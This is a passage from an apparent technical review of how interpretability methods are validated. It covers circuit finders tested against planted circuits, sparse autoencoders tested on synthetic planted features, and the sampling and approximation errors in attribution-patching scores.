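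A method can score highly at ranking connections and still return an inaccurate circuit. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, the typical planted circuit contains 5.7% of the network's connections. A graph-learning method had a median area under the curve of 0.946 on 16 held-out cases, where 1 is perfect. But when it had to return a circuit no larger than the planted one, its median precision was 0.53 and its median recall 0.46, so about half the connections it returned were wrong. ACDC and EAP had better precision and recall, despite slightly lower areas under the curve. EAP-IG had the highest median area when the curve was built from ten fixed circuit sizes, but ACDC had the highest when the curve used every available threshold.

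### Checking the label

All these scores assume that the planted circuit is the right answer. The evidence for this is the accuracy on validation data, which Gupta and colleagues sampled at random. The smallest validation sets have 4,000 inputs. With one swap per input, if a swap fails with probability $p$, the chance that all 4,000 succeed is $(1-p)^{4000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 3/4,000. A perfect score therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.075%.

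That limit applies only to the average over all unassigned components. If there are ten, each gets about 400 of the swaps, and the limit for any one of them rises to about 0.75%. The validation data are also not an independent test, because Gupta and colleagues stopped training when the validation score reached 100% and so used the data to help select the network.

Their more detailed results show some leakage. In the fraction network, swapping one unassigned component changed the output 9% of the time. In a network that extracts the unique tokens from a string, swapping the worst such component changed the output 4% of the time. The 9% figure may reflect how close two numbers must be to count as equal. That explanation is less plausible for the second network because it outputs categories.

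A complete second route to the answer is unlikely to survive training. When the trainer overwrites the planted component with its value from $s$, a second route would still carry the answer for $b$ and pull the output back towards it, which the IIT loss penalises. But the losses permit subtler contributions, such as an unassigned component adding the same amount on every input. Swaps can't detect such a constant, as with the token positions in the compiled fraction program, but setting the component to zero does reveal it. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median unassigned component changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but point out that zeroing is widely considered unreliable.

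The strict loss for the main models swapped only one unassigned component at a time, so it could miss the contribution of a pair if either component could compensate for the other. Gupta and colleagues also replaced all the unassigned components at once with their average values. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks then ranged from 63% to 100%. On the fraction task, where answers within 0.05 counted as correct, accuracy fell to zero, although 84% of answers were within 0.25. Replacing so many values at once can push a network far outside its normal range, so these drops suggest hidden contributions but do not prove them.

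For the later models, Gupta and colleagues changed the strict loss to swap a random half of the unassigned components together, to discourage backups. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models. They replaced every value outside the planted circuit with one from another input, and the circuit's answers matched the full network's between 97.3% and 100% of the time. The planted circuit therefore accounts for all or nearly all of these models' behaviour.

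A separate problem is that training fixes which attention heads matter, but not which of a head's inputs (its queries, keys and values) matter. There is therefore no ground truth for scoring a finder that reports individual inputs, so validators usually merge them into whole heads first. The listed connections can also be incomplete. Geng and colleagues found that copying only the connections listed for a planted circuit can leave out some that the circuit needs, so they kept every outgoing connection of each planted component instead. Scoring against the original list would penalize a finder for returning one of those extra connections.

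A validator also has to check the collection of models as a whole. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* excluded one released model as defective and 48 more because they had the same circuits as 8 others. An average over all 86 models therefore counts some circuits many times.

Other researchers have used the same training for different tests. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* plants one program in networks of many shapes, with two to six layers, to test whether a method recognises the networks as equivalent. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds labels for what each component does. It gives a language model the correct circuit and asks it to explain each component, which removes circuit finding as a source of error.

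### Known circuits and faithfulness in MIB

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, scores circuit finders both on a planted model and on ordinary language models. Its planted model solves the indirect-object task with six layers of four heads. On the language models, there is no answer key, so MIB measures faithfulness, or how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves when values from another input replace everything outside it:

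$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the other input, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the full model's. MIB measures this for circuits $C_k$ that keep a proportion $k$ of the connections, and summarises the results in two scores:

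$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, so higher is better. CMD, the circuit–model distance, measures how far circuits depart from the model in either direction, so lower is better. The table compares the planted-model score with CMD on the indirect-object task for two language models:

| Method | Planted model (area under curve) | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) |
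|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, replacing with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

One version of EAP-IG scores highest on the planted model and is at or near the top on both language models. MIB recommends the other version, which has the best average faithfulness across all its tasks but only a middling score on the planted circuit. Across the ten methods MIB ran on all three models, the rank correlation between the planted-model score and CMD is about 0 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for Qwen. Exact patching causes much of the disagreement on GPT-2, but leaving it out raises the correlation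 only to about 0.35. Small differences in the first column mean little because there is only one planted circuit.

The result for exact patching is surprising because it is the only method in the table that measures each connection's effect without approximation. MIB suggests two possible reasons. It used fewer examples for exact patching because the method is slow, and measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. Too few examples can't easily explain a score of 0.28, since noise should pull a score towards the random result and not below it, so a systematic cause is more likely. For example, if the ranking used signed effects, connections that lower the right answer's score would rank below connections that do nothing.

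Later work has mostly pursued faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. Combining several methods' scores gave the strongest CPR results. A team that discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between resamples of the data did especially well on CMD. None of the new entries has a score on the planted model, so the competition could not show whether the more faithful circuits were also more correct.

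Two studies from 2026 suggest that measures of connection recovery and faithfulness can disagree. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied both to the same planted models. The graph-learning method and the connection-level version of Subnetwork Probing found the known connections about equally well, but Subnetwork Probing's circuits were more faithful. Since the models were the same, the disagreement must come from the measures.

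Geng and colleagues tested the faithfulness score without a circuit finder. They made variants of each planted circuit by swapping some of its components for others without changing its size. They then compared circuits in pairs, checking whether faithfulness (measured by KL divergence) favoured the circuit that matched the full network's answers less often on new inputs. It did so in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the model, when ablation used values from other inputs, and in up to 70% when it used zeros.

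The results with zeros are hard to dismiss, because the preferred circuit was often tens of percentage points worse. The results with other inputs' values are weaker evidence of an oracle failure. Each score used only 100 prompts, and the median loss was about half a percentage point, so sampling error could account for many of these reversals. The judgment that one circuit is better also rests only on a second measure, which replaces everything outside the circuit too. To find out why the score was wrong, Geng and colleagues restored some of the original values outside the circuits in 100 reversals that had persisted on new prompts. This corrected the preference in 96 of them, which supports their view that the replaced values disturb the components inside a circuit.

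They also ran circuit finders on the ten planted models. EAP-IG's circuits were the same size as the planted ones and, in every case, matched the full network at least as often on average. So a finder can return a circuit that works better than the planted one and still score lower for the connections the two don't share.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

If a tool fails on a planted model, the cause can't be the network's size or compiled weights, but it might be the unusual training. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that can't find circuits there won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. EAP's results give some reason to doubt this. EAP came last on their 16 models, where gradients were very small, but on GPT-2 small its circuits matched the model's behaviour as closely as EAP-IG's did.

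A validator can test this explanation by replacing EAP's approximate scores with exact patching scores and keeping everything else the same, including the input pairs, the rule for choosing connections and the answer key. If the mistakes disappear, they came from approximation error. MIB's comparison doesn't isolate approximation error because the exact scores also used fewer examples, so sampling error may have risen as approximation error fell. Planted models are small enough to compute exact scores without using fewer examples. The median network in the held-out set of *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* has 262 connections, so exact scores for 1,000 input pairs take 262,000 patched runs of a tiny network.

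If the mistakes remain, the validator should next add input pairs until the exact scores stop changing, which rules out sampling error. The validator should then check for a search failure by scoring the planted circuit with the tool's own criterion, and for a label error by measuring the effect of everything the answer key leaves out. Mistakes that remain after all these checks are oracle failures.

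One likely source is the practice of scoring connections separately. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the exact effects of patching two connections one at a time, and $\delta_{12}$ is the effect of patching both, their interaction is:

$$I = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2$$

When two connections feed an OR gate, like the one in the first section, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are both 0 and the whole effect is in the interaction, so a tool has to patch both connections at once to find either.

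## Testing on planted features

Planted circuits are a poor test for feature extractors because the InterpBench networks have few overlapping features to separate. Instead of using a network, researchers therefore invent a set of features, combine them into artificial activations and train the extractor on those activations. The ground truth is the list of features and a record of which were active in each example.

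### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual explanation for how a network fits in more features than it has dimensions is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, that these directions overlap, and that only a few features are active at a time. An activation $x$ would then be a sparse sum:

$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength, which is 0 for most features.

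A sparse autoencoder tries to recover both the directions and the strengths from $x$ alone. Its encoder computes a long list of codes, $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ sets most of them to 0. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. The codes are estimates of the strengths, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, known as the dictionary, are estimates of the directions. Training minimises this loss:

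$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the codes' sizes, and minimizing it pushes most codes to 0. The true features do not appear in the loss because nobody knows them in a real model. The assumption is that the sparsest accurate reconstruction will use the true features.

Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ largest codes for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest codes across a batch, averaging $k$ per input. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit. Matryoshka autoencoders also require the first few units to rebuild the activation without the rest, which encourages those units to learn general features.

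Finding the best codes for a given dictionary normally takes an iterative calculation for every input. The encoder replaces this with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this shortcut is exact only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough, and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an approximation error remains.

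### Good reconstruction without the features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They switched each feature on with probability 0.00625, so about 20 were active in each example, and gave the active ones random strengths close to 1. They also gave the autoencoders 3,200 units and a target of 20 active codes, so a wrong dictionary size or sparsity setting could not explain a failure.

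BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which would normally pass as a fairly good reconstruction. A feature counted as found if some dictionary column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features and the other two did about as badly, while TopK found 99.9%.

In a second setting, the most common features appeared in about 1 example in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

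These results show that good reconstruction does not imply recovery, but they don't explain why three designs failed. In the first setting, the data must have contained enough information to find the directions, since TopK found them. In the second, some features may have rarely appeared during training, so part of the shortfall could be sampling error.

### Sorting the causes

A validator who planted the features can compute the loss at the right answer and compare it with the loss that training reached. The full procedure has four steps:

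1. Give the planted directions to a sparse decoder that works out each input's codes from scratch. If it can't recover the strengths, no autoencoder should be expected to.
2. Freeze the autoencoder's dictionary at the planted directions, train only the encoder, and measure the loss on a large fresh sample. If this loss is higher than the ordinary autoencoder's, the objective is at fault. This is an oracle failure unless step 4 traces it to the encoder.
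3. If the loss at the planted directions is lower, training has missed a better solution. Train again with more data. If the features now appear, the problem was an estimation failure. If they don't, it is a search failure.
4. If step 2 blamed the objective, repeat the comparison with exact codes for both dictionaries. If the planted directions now have the lower loss, the encoder's approximation caused the trouble.

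The objective can rank a wrong dictionary first. Suppose one feature stands for "animal" and another for "dog", so the second is active only when the first is. Suppose also that their directions are perpendicular and their strengths are 1. With the true dictionary, an example containing a dog has two codes of 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A wrong dictionary could replace the "dog" direction with one halfway between the two. A single code of $\sqrt{2}$ then rebuilds the same activation, and the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. For other animals, the penalty is $\lambda$ with either dictionary. The wrong dictionary therefore has the lower loss on every sufficiently large sample, so more data can't help.

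Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports that a recent research agenda on superposition contains a proof of this result for two nested features when the codes are exact. His experiments show that trained autoencoders don't necessarily behave like the theoretical optimum. He planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to half of them nested inside others, and looked for the point at which recovery gives way to merging. He saw neither recovery nor merging in 200 training runs. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, and no run found more than a small fraction of the features.

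Doubling the training time hardly changed this, and a further 3,300 runs with a more common training method also produced no full recovery and no merging, so simple undertraining is an unlikely explanation. Plascencia leaves the cause open and did not compute the loss at the planted dictionary, which is easy to do with exact codes. The reconstruction error is 0, and when half the pairs are nested, about six features are active with an average strength of 1.5, so the loss is about $9\lambda$. If the final training loss is higher than that, the planted dictionary with exact codes has a lower loss than the learned one, and the encoder or the search must be responsible.

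### What the theory adds

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the planted directions can minimise the reconstruction loss even when the codes are wrong. The proof covers autoencoders that have no sparsity penalty and share weights between encoder and decoder, and it assumes that overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons.

One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. If the strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two partly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first and the third disappears. The directions are correct, but no decoder could reliably recover the strengths from this activation, because strengths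 of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same one. The loss comparison in step 2 would miss this problem, which is why the sparse decoder comes first.

Cui and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears as features become extremely sparse, because two features are then almost never active together. In that limit, the planted directions are the only optimum if the dictionary has exactly the right size.

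A proof about the optimum does not guarantee that training will reach it. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that one training method recovers every feature if the data follow their statistical model and certain conditions hold. The method drops the usual penalty and adjusts each unit's bias to control how often the unit is active. The proof rules out search failures as well as oracle failures, but only for data of that kind.

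### Which checks researchers have run

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, come closest to the full procedure. They first gave the true directions to FISTA, an iterative sparse decoder. Its codes correlated with the true strengths at 0.95 or higher for up to 10,000 features, and at 0.83 or higher on combinations of features held out of training, so the problem was solvable.

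Next, they kept each trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The codes hardly improved, because the dictionary's directions were wrong. Finally, they varied the amount of data, using 100 features in 47 dimensions. A classical method that alternates between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary improved from a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 examples, so its early errors were estimation failures. The autoencoders did not match it however much data they had.

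Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is learning the dictionary, not inferring the codes. That is right about a finished autoencoder, but a poor encoder could also be why training produces a poor dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) supports this possibility. Recomputing the codes after training helped little when the dictionary was bad, but a method that solves for each example's codes *during* training recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 of its synthetic settings, including some where autoencoders did badly. However, the classical method in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* also solves for the codes during training, and it too learned poor dictionaries once there were thousands of features.

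*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger and more realistic generator. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form hierarchies like the one for animals and dogs. The autoencoders have only 4,096 units, because autoencoders for language models probably have fewer units than the model has features. The best design had an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect, for identifying when its features were active. Simple classifiers trained with labels scored 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to identify those features was available.

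Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to the objective as the cause. If a dictionary has too few units, a unit that mixes several features can reduce the squared error more than a unit that represents one of them. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, because even a feature with the lowest planned frequency, 1 in 2,000, would appear about 100,000 times in the 200 million training examples.

The results on Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose active units one at a time, fit this explanation. These autoencoders had the best reconstruction of any design but recovered the planted directions poorly, and their reconstruction improved when those directions overlapped more. This suggests an oracle failure, though the comparison is not clean because the designs also encode differently.

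Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same generator, and the results suggest a search failure in BatchTopK. With 20 active codes, TopK explained 90% of the variance and BatchTopK 80%. The average true feature had a best match of 0.64 in TopK's dictionary and 0.32 in BatchTopK's. BatchTopK only has to keep 20 codes on average, so a solution much like TopK's should have been available to it and would have had a lower loss under BatchTopK's own objective. Loading TopK's weights into BatchTopK and measuring the loss would show whether BatchTopK missed a better solution.

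The two studies also differ on Matryoshka, which had the best features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests and the worst of the four in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. The two teams trained the autoencoders differently and matched features by different rules, so neither ranking is safe to generalise.

The table below lists the checks each study reports. It also applies a rule of thumb from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who found that sparse decoding starts to work when the number of dimensions reaches about $2k\ln(N/k)$, where $N$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number active.

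| Study | Dimensions (needed by the rule) | Sparse decoder given the true directions | Amount of data varied | Loss at the planted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, data test | 47 (46) | Yes | Yes | Not in the main results |
| Plascencia | 64 (55) | No | No, but he varied training time | No |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 (420) | No, but they trained labelled classifiers | No | No |
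| Korznikov and colleagues, own generator | 100 (203) | No | No | No |

Korznikov and colleagues' own generator has only half the dimensions this rule requires. The rule is only a guide, because it comes from a generator with different strengths. It also applies to recovering codes, not directions. A method can learn directions by combining evidence from many examples, as TopK did, even if no decoder can recover every code in a single example. Still, this generator may be too hard to be a fair test of codes. Running FISTA with the true directions would show whether it is.

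None of the four papers includes the loss comparison in its main results, although the comparison needs only one extra training run with a frozen dictionary. The evidence that the objective or the search is at fault is therefore indirect.

### Random baselines on real models

Nobody can compare an autoencoder's dictionary with the true features of a real model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether high scores require learned features by randomising part of the autoencoder and leaving the language model intact. Earlier controls randomised the network under study.

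They trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. In one baseline they fixed the decoder at random directions, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen", they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active codes:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one unit | Causal editing |
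|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the single most relevant unit predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing some codes can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. The soft-frozen version also came close on interpretability (0.88 against 0.90), which measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activity from a short description.

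Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each score, but no single baseline does well on every score. Across two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on causal editing and 21 of 30 on probing.

The soft-frozen baseline is also not fully random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen unit can learn a great deal about a feature. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95 lowers the possible similarity to 0.31, but the causal editing score fell only to 0.68.

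The weaker conclusion holds and is enough for a validator. A probing accuracy of 0.69 is no evidence that a dictionary contains the model's features, because a dictionary of random directions can achieve it. The relevant measure is how far the dictionary's accuracy exceeds that of the baselines.

### Do the usual scores track recovery?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether benchmark scores are reliable. He trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench generator, adapted three common scores to it, and compared them with how well each autoencoder recovered the planted features. He also built a perfect autoencoder by hand, containing 4,096 of the planted directions and their exact strengths. This amounts to an oracle test of a score, since a sound score should rank the perfect autoencoder at or near the top.

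Spurious correlation removal failed this test. It measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears after the experimenter removes the units linked to a misleading attribute. At its standard setting, which removes ten units, it ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 units removed, the metric's rank correlation with direction recovery was −0.64, so autoencoders that recovered the directions better tended to score worse.

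Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing the units for one concept damages that concept's classifier more than the classifiers for other concepts. At the standard setting, its scores had a correlation close to 0 with how well the planted directions were recovered. Probing with 16 units did better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87. But on single features, nearly every trained autoencoder had over 99% accuracy, while their average match to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore identify a bad dictionary but can't tell good ones apart.

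Chanin measured noise separately by scoring one real autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 23% of the average for one version of targeted probe perturbation and 0.2% for a version of probing that uses 113 datasets. Averaging more runs would reduce that noise but would not correct the ranking of the perfect autoencoder. Interpretability and causal editing remain unchecked because testing them requires real language, which the generator does not produce.

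### If real activations are not sparse sums

Every generator in this section builds activations as sparse sums of fixed directions. Activations in real models may not have this structure. For example, some concepts may lie along curves or surfaces instead of single directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a lower bound, since an autoencoder that fails when its own assumption holds is unlikely to succeed when it doesn't. This is a good argument against a general claim that autoencoders recover features. It is weaker as a prediction about any particular model, because a generator can be harder than a real model in other ways. Random directions may overlap in ways that are harder to separate than those a network learns, and Korznikov and colleagues' generator may activate too many features at once.

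Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders, not the assumption. Their results show that autoencoders can fail for reasons unrelated to the assumption, but in real models the assumption could also be wrong. The benchmark reproduces several patterns from language models, such as Matryoshka's good probing results despite poor reconstruction. This supports their conclusion, though the same pattern can have different causes.

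Success may not transfer either. TopK did best on both generators, but on Gemma-2-2B the random baselines scored about as close to it as to the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues take this to mean that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified setting, but their scores can't establish that because the scores don't measure recovery. The advantage of classical sparse coding carried over, but it was small. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using its codes were right 95.8% of the time on average, against 94.6% with TopK's codes and 95.6% with the raw activations.

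Board games offer ground truth that does not depend on the assumption. A network trained on the moves of chess games has to keep track of the board, and researchers know the position after every move. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the best autoencoders reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for labelled classifiers and 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a random network. The autoencoders found much of what the network had learned about the board, but missed some of it. This test only shows which facts about the board a dictionary captures. Nobody planted the directions, so there is no correct dictionary at which to compute the loss.

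## Adding sampling noise and approximation one at a time

A method that has passed its oracle tests still has to work with a sample of inputs, and often with a formula that approximates the exact quantities with less compute. Either can introduce errors. A validator who adds both at once can't tell which one caused an error, so it is better to start from the exact case and add them one at a time.

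### The procedure

Keep the network, the ground truth and the rule for choosing an answer fixed, and measure the error at each step:

1. Score everything exactly on the whole population of inputs. This is the oracle test.
2. Switch to the cheaper formula, still on the whole population. Any new error is approximation error.
3. Run both the exact scores and the formula on random samples of increasing size, with many samples at each size. Any new error is sampling error.
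4. Draw the samples from a different distribution, such as reworded prompts. The right answer may change along with the inputs, so recompute the exact scores too.

The next step is to plot the error against the sample size $n$. Sampling error in an average shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the data roughly halves it. Approximation error does not depend on $n$, so the curve levels off above zero. An oracle error also produces a plateau, but it is already visible in step 1.

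Suppose a formula is off by $b$ on average and its scores have a spread (standard deviation) of $s$ across inputs, both as fractions of the true score. The typical error of an average over $n$ inputs is then $\sqrt{b^2 + s^2/n}$. The table gives three made-up cases:

| Inputs sampled | Exact scores ($s = 0.5$, $b = 0$) | Noisier formula ($s = 1.5$, $b = 0$) | Noisier and biased ($s = 1.5$, $b = 0.1$) |
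|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| 100 | 5% | 15% | 18% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 900 | 1.7% | 5% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 10% |

With 25 inputs, the last two columns look alike, so a validator who stopped there would recommend more data for both. If the curve is still falling at the largest feasible sample, the curve alone doesn't show where it will level off. Step 2 gives that level directly.

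### The cheaper formula in circuit finding

Let $m(a)$ be the model's output score when a connection carries the value $a$. If the value is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on a contrasting one, exact patching measures

$$S = m(a') - m(a)$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in value by the gradient at the original prompt:

$$\hat S_{\text{EAP}} = (a' - a)\cdot\nabla m(a)$$

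The variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, uses an average of $K$ gradients. In its most common form, $\nabla m_k$ is the gradient when the input is a fraction $k/K$ of the way from one prompt to the other:

$$\hat S_{\text{IG}} = (a' - a)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla m_k$$

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so scoring them exactly for 1,000 prompts takes about 65 million runs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP scores all the connections for a prompt with two forward runs and one backward pass.

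EAP saves computation but loses a lot of accuracy. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced EAP, found only a weak relationship between EAP scores and exact ones ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.53, which the paper interprets as a sign that EAP makes effects look twice as large as they are. But the slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27} = 0.52$, so the spreads are almost equal and the low slope mostly reflects scatter, which halving every score would not fix.

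Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that much of the scatter doesn't average out over many prompts. A component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, and the errors left after averaging mostly have the same sign, which produces a plateau. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

Recurring errors are predictable, so they can be partly corrected. Zhang and colleagues measured exact effects on a few prompts, calculated each component's average error, and added it to the formula's average for new prompts. On a task about completing facts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. Estimating the average effects directly from the same exact measurements was 6 to 15 times worse, presumably because the formula's errors vary less between prompts than the effects do.

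The plateau can also come down through more computation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the error of the one-gradient formula as

$$S - \hat S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. Calculating the first term as well brings the cost to about three times that of a backward pass. In the first section's example, where the output is the square of a value that goes from 0 to 1, EAP's estimate is 0. The second derivative is 2, so the correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1^2 = 1$, which is exactly right. For larger changes, the correction can be split into $K$ steps, and the upper limit on the remaining error then shrinks as $1/K^2$. With five steps, it removed up to 82% of the error on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

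Zhang and Wang also treat a correction that is large relative to the estimate as a warning sign. A validator can compute this ratio on models too large for step 2. *AtP* (2024) offers another check for such models. It uses the approximate formula to set aside the components that seem to matter, then runs exact patching on random subsets of the rest. The results put a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect that the formula missed.

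### How much data the scores need

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues measured the noise by computing exact scores for GPT-2 small's connections on individual prompts. The prompts came from the indirect-object task and the "greater-than" task, in which the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each connection, they divided the spread of its scores across prompts by their mean, a ratio known as the *coefficient of variation* (CV). The CV was often about 0.5 for exact scores and above 1 for EAP.

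When scores are averaged over $n$ prompts, the relative standard error is $\text{CV}/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 prompts, the error is 5% if the CV is 0.5 and 15% if it is 1.5. At a CV of 1.5, reducing the error to 5% takes 900 prompts.

EAP's scores generally had a smaller spread than the exact scores, but their mean shrank by a larger proportion, so their spread relative to the mean was higher. This increases sampling error. The formula's shift in the mean is approximation error, which using more prompts doesn't remove.

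Exact scores can vary between prompts even when the mechanism is fixed, so the variation that Méloux and colleagues describe as a fundamental instability may have a milder explanation. In the fraction program, a compiled model, patching the connection that carries `is_x` changes the output for about 85% of random pairs of five-token inputs and has no effect on the rest. If each pair scores 1 when the output changes and 0 when it doesn't, the CV is 0.41, even though the program is the same for every pair. A CV of 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the mechanism varies from prompt to prompt.

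Errors of a few per cent can change a circuit finder's output because it has to turn scores into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose it keeps every connection with an average score above 1, and one connection has a true score of 1.05. The finder drops this connection about 17% of the time if the relative standard error is 5%, and 38% of the time if it is 15%. Reducing the risk to 1% takes about 600 prompts if the CV is 0.5 and 5,400 if it is 1.5. A true score of 1.01 would require more than 20 times as many prompts, and some connection is always likely to be close enough to the threshold to flip.

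### How much resampled circuits overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 15 have an index of 15/25 = 0.6.

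Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the two tasks above and subject–verb agreement. They varied the data in three ways. The *bootstrap* draws a new dataset of the same size from the original one with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times. They also generated fresh datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The last column below averages only the five combinations of model and task for which they report all three results:

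| Change to the data | Mean overlap, as reported | Mean overlap, same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

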